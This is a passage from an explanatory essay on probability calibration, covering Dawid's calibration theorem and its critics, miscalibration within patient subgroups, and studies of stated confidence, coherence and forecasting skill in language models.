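The proof uses each day's error, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero each evening, whatever has happened before, so the forecaster can't expect errors to accumulate in one direction. Over n selected days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most 0.5 / √n, or about 0.016 for 1,000 days.

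The theorem assumes that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), forecasters who get this feedback always expect to be calibrated, but those who don't get it may not. The doctor described earlier, who thinks that a drug cures either 80% of patients or 20%, gives each patient a 50% chance of being cured. If the doctor never learns who was cured, the forecast stays at 50%. The doctor is coherent but expects to be badly calibrated, because the doctor is sure that the share of cures will be nowhere near 50%.

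According to Dawid, the theorem implies that a coherent forecaster who hears the results must ignore even overwhelming evidence of bad calibration. Suppose that it has rained on only 20% of the thousands of days to which a forecaster gave 30%. Saying 20% next time seems sensible, but Dawid considers this correction incoherent. The forecaster knew the record so far when giving each new 30%, and coherent beliefs already include what to conclude from every possible record. The forecaster has also given probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run, which violates Cromwell's rule because such miscalibration can obviously happen. Dawid wrote that the result had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere.

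In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He pointed out that coherence requires very little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. No finite record strictly contradicts a claim about the endless future. The theorem also assumes that forecasters have worked out in advance how every future observation and discovery would change their forecasts, which nobody could do. Real forecasters have at best a rough version of such a plan, and it seems reasonable for them to replace it when it works badly.

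Dawid had wondered whether a forecaster with coherent beliefs could take past forecasts and outcomes into account and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that this is impossible. The difficulty is that, whatever method the forecaster uses, it could rain on every day when the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and on no other day. The forecasts would then be miscalibrated.

Expert systems largely avoid the puzzle. Dawid says the puzzle would be harmless for a medical diagnosis program, because people use such a program only while it seems to work, and change or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. The program's probabilities can be coherent for each patient even if the builder's decision to replace them does not follow from Bayes's theorem.

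### Whether the check concedes the frequentist's point

De Finetti held that probabilities exist only as beliefs, so he would have disagreed with a frequentist who may argue that checking a 30% probability by counting outcomes admits it was a frequency all along. But as Dawid explains in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (2018), de Finetti thought a person's description of the world should take full account of what the person knows and aim to be a good one, so "subjective" did not mean "anything goes". He told a symposium in Berkeley that the subjective theory drops restrictions that other theories impose, and is therefore a fair basis for comparing them.

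Lindley could add that the scoring rules he used against Shafer can be applied to a single forecast and its outcome, so they can penalise a forecast about room-temperature superconductivity without placing it in a population of similar events. An average over many forecasts only summarises the individual penalties.

*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and calls limiting frequencies irrelevant to judging the probability of any event. It redefines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and shows that every coherent body of opinion is calibrated in this sense. This protects the personal view, but it means calibration can no longer distinguish good coherent opinions from bad ones. The program that gave a 99% probability of plague to everyone with a headache was coherent, so it would be well calibrated by this definition.

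Dawid's position seems the most useful. He grants that calibration resembles the frequency definition, but calibration needs no repeated trials under constant conditions. A 30% forecast of rain is usually better understood as an estimate of whether it will rain than of a hidden true probability. A subjectivist who checks forecasts by counting outcomes concedes that frequencies are evidence about how good a person's beliefs are, but can still give probabilities to events that a frequentist must leave out.

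### Right on average and wrong in a group

Anyone checking a program's forecasts has to decide which ones to count together, which brings back the reference class problem. Suppose a program gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 15 of the 100 younger patients and 45 of the 100 older ones have it. The forecast matches the overall rate of 60 in 200, but it is too high for the younger patients and too low for the older ones. If a treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 40%, the program will advise against it for every older patient, although 45% of them have the disease.

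The cardiologists at Great Ormond Street were reliable overall but badly wrong about babies with non-urgent heart disease. They expected all of these babies to come to doctors' attention because of a heart murmur without other symptoms. In the records, this was the main problem for only 11 of 21. Another five had heart failure, which the cardiologists had given a probability of 0. They were more accurate about babies with an underdeveloped left side of the heart, expecting 30% to 40% to grunt, and 7 of 19 (37%) did.

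Dawid gives an example in which the program's model is at fault. A forecaster treats the days as exchangeable and starts with one imagined rainy day and one imagined dry one. If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, the forecasts settle at 30% and look well calibrated. But suppose wet days come in runs, so that it rains on 60% of the days after a rainy day. Checking only those days shows that their forecasts are half what they should be. Von Mises's check on hospital records works the same way, by looking only at the patients who came directly after a sick one.

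No program can pass every such check on a finite set of records. If a builder tests 20 unrelated groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look miscalibrated even if none is. It is therefore better to choose the groups before looking at the results, starting with those where a wrong probability would do the most harm.

### Confidence stated by language models

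A language model can give a probability with each answer, and researchers can score these probabilities as they would a person's. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished questions, each with four possible answers, to 15 models. Some involved calculation or picturing objects in space. Others asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, or for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and saying 25% each time gives a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

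These scores also reflect how many questions a model got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time. The volunteer could have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, but scored 0.105. The volunteer nearly matched the best models despite getting fewer answers right, because they were good at telling which of their answers were right. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

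Calibration also varied with the kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about objects in space and words in books, but slightly underconfident about facts it could not have learned. Averaging over all the questions partly cancels these opposite errors.

Instead of the Brier score, many studies of language models report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both point out that a model can bring this error to zero by quoting its overall accuracy every time, like Physician A. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also read the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5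 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. A builder who wants to use one of these models therefore has to test its calibration.

A proper score gives people a reason to say what they believe, but a language model's stated confidence may not match its best internal estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models. One pattern in this activity gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was correct, but stated confidence correlated with a different, almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence followed the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error.

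### Agreement between related answers

A model can be well calibrated on each form of a question and still give inconsistent probabilities in a particular case. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to it not being supported. Someone could choose bets at these probabilities that guarantee the system a loss. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would give it a better Brier score whether or not the claim is supported.

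Li and colleagues tested 480 pairs, each consisting of a statement and its denial, whose probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues took them from the chances it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. With the second method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs. It is therefore unclear which of Qwen's numbers, if any, a builder should treat as the model's degree of belief.

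In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested a harder kind of agreement. In one set of problems, a model reads a source's record of past reports and a new claim from that source, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that the source is careful, the probability of the claim if the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careless. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless.

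GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than two percentage points on average, without training for this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 missed by more, both by about the same amount. GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but much of Gemini's inconsistency remained however Potash phrased the question.

Because the exact probabilities in these problems were known, Potash could also check whether inconsistent answers were inaccurate. For every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, because if a direct answer and an answer built from its parts differ by 20 percentage points, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 or more. A builder can therefore use contradictions to find doubtful answers before any outcomes are known. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since coherent answers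 can all be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the same idea to forecasts, scoring a model by the profit a trader could make from its contradictions. This is convenient when the events are months away.

### Forecasting one-off events

Forecasting contests use questions about single events, to which a strict frequentist would not assign a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs, each group competing as a team. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

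The result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Individual professionals took the first four places in a ranking of all people and programs. The AI team also wasn't typical, since a team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by about 12 points. The scores compare forecasters on the same questions, which is fair because some questions are much harder than others. But they measure relative skill, not whether either team's 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time.

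Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found the best systems about level with them. Some of the questions came with the current price on a prediction market, where people trade bets on the event. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Repeating the price would have beaten most of the field, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster knows something the market doesn't.
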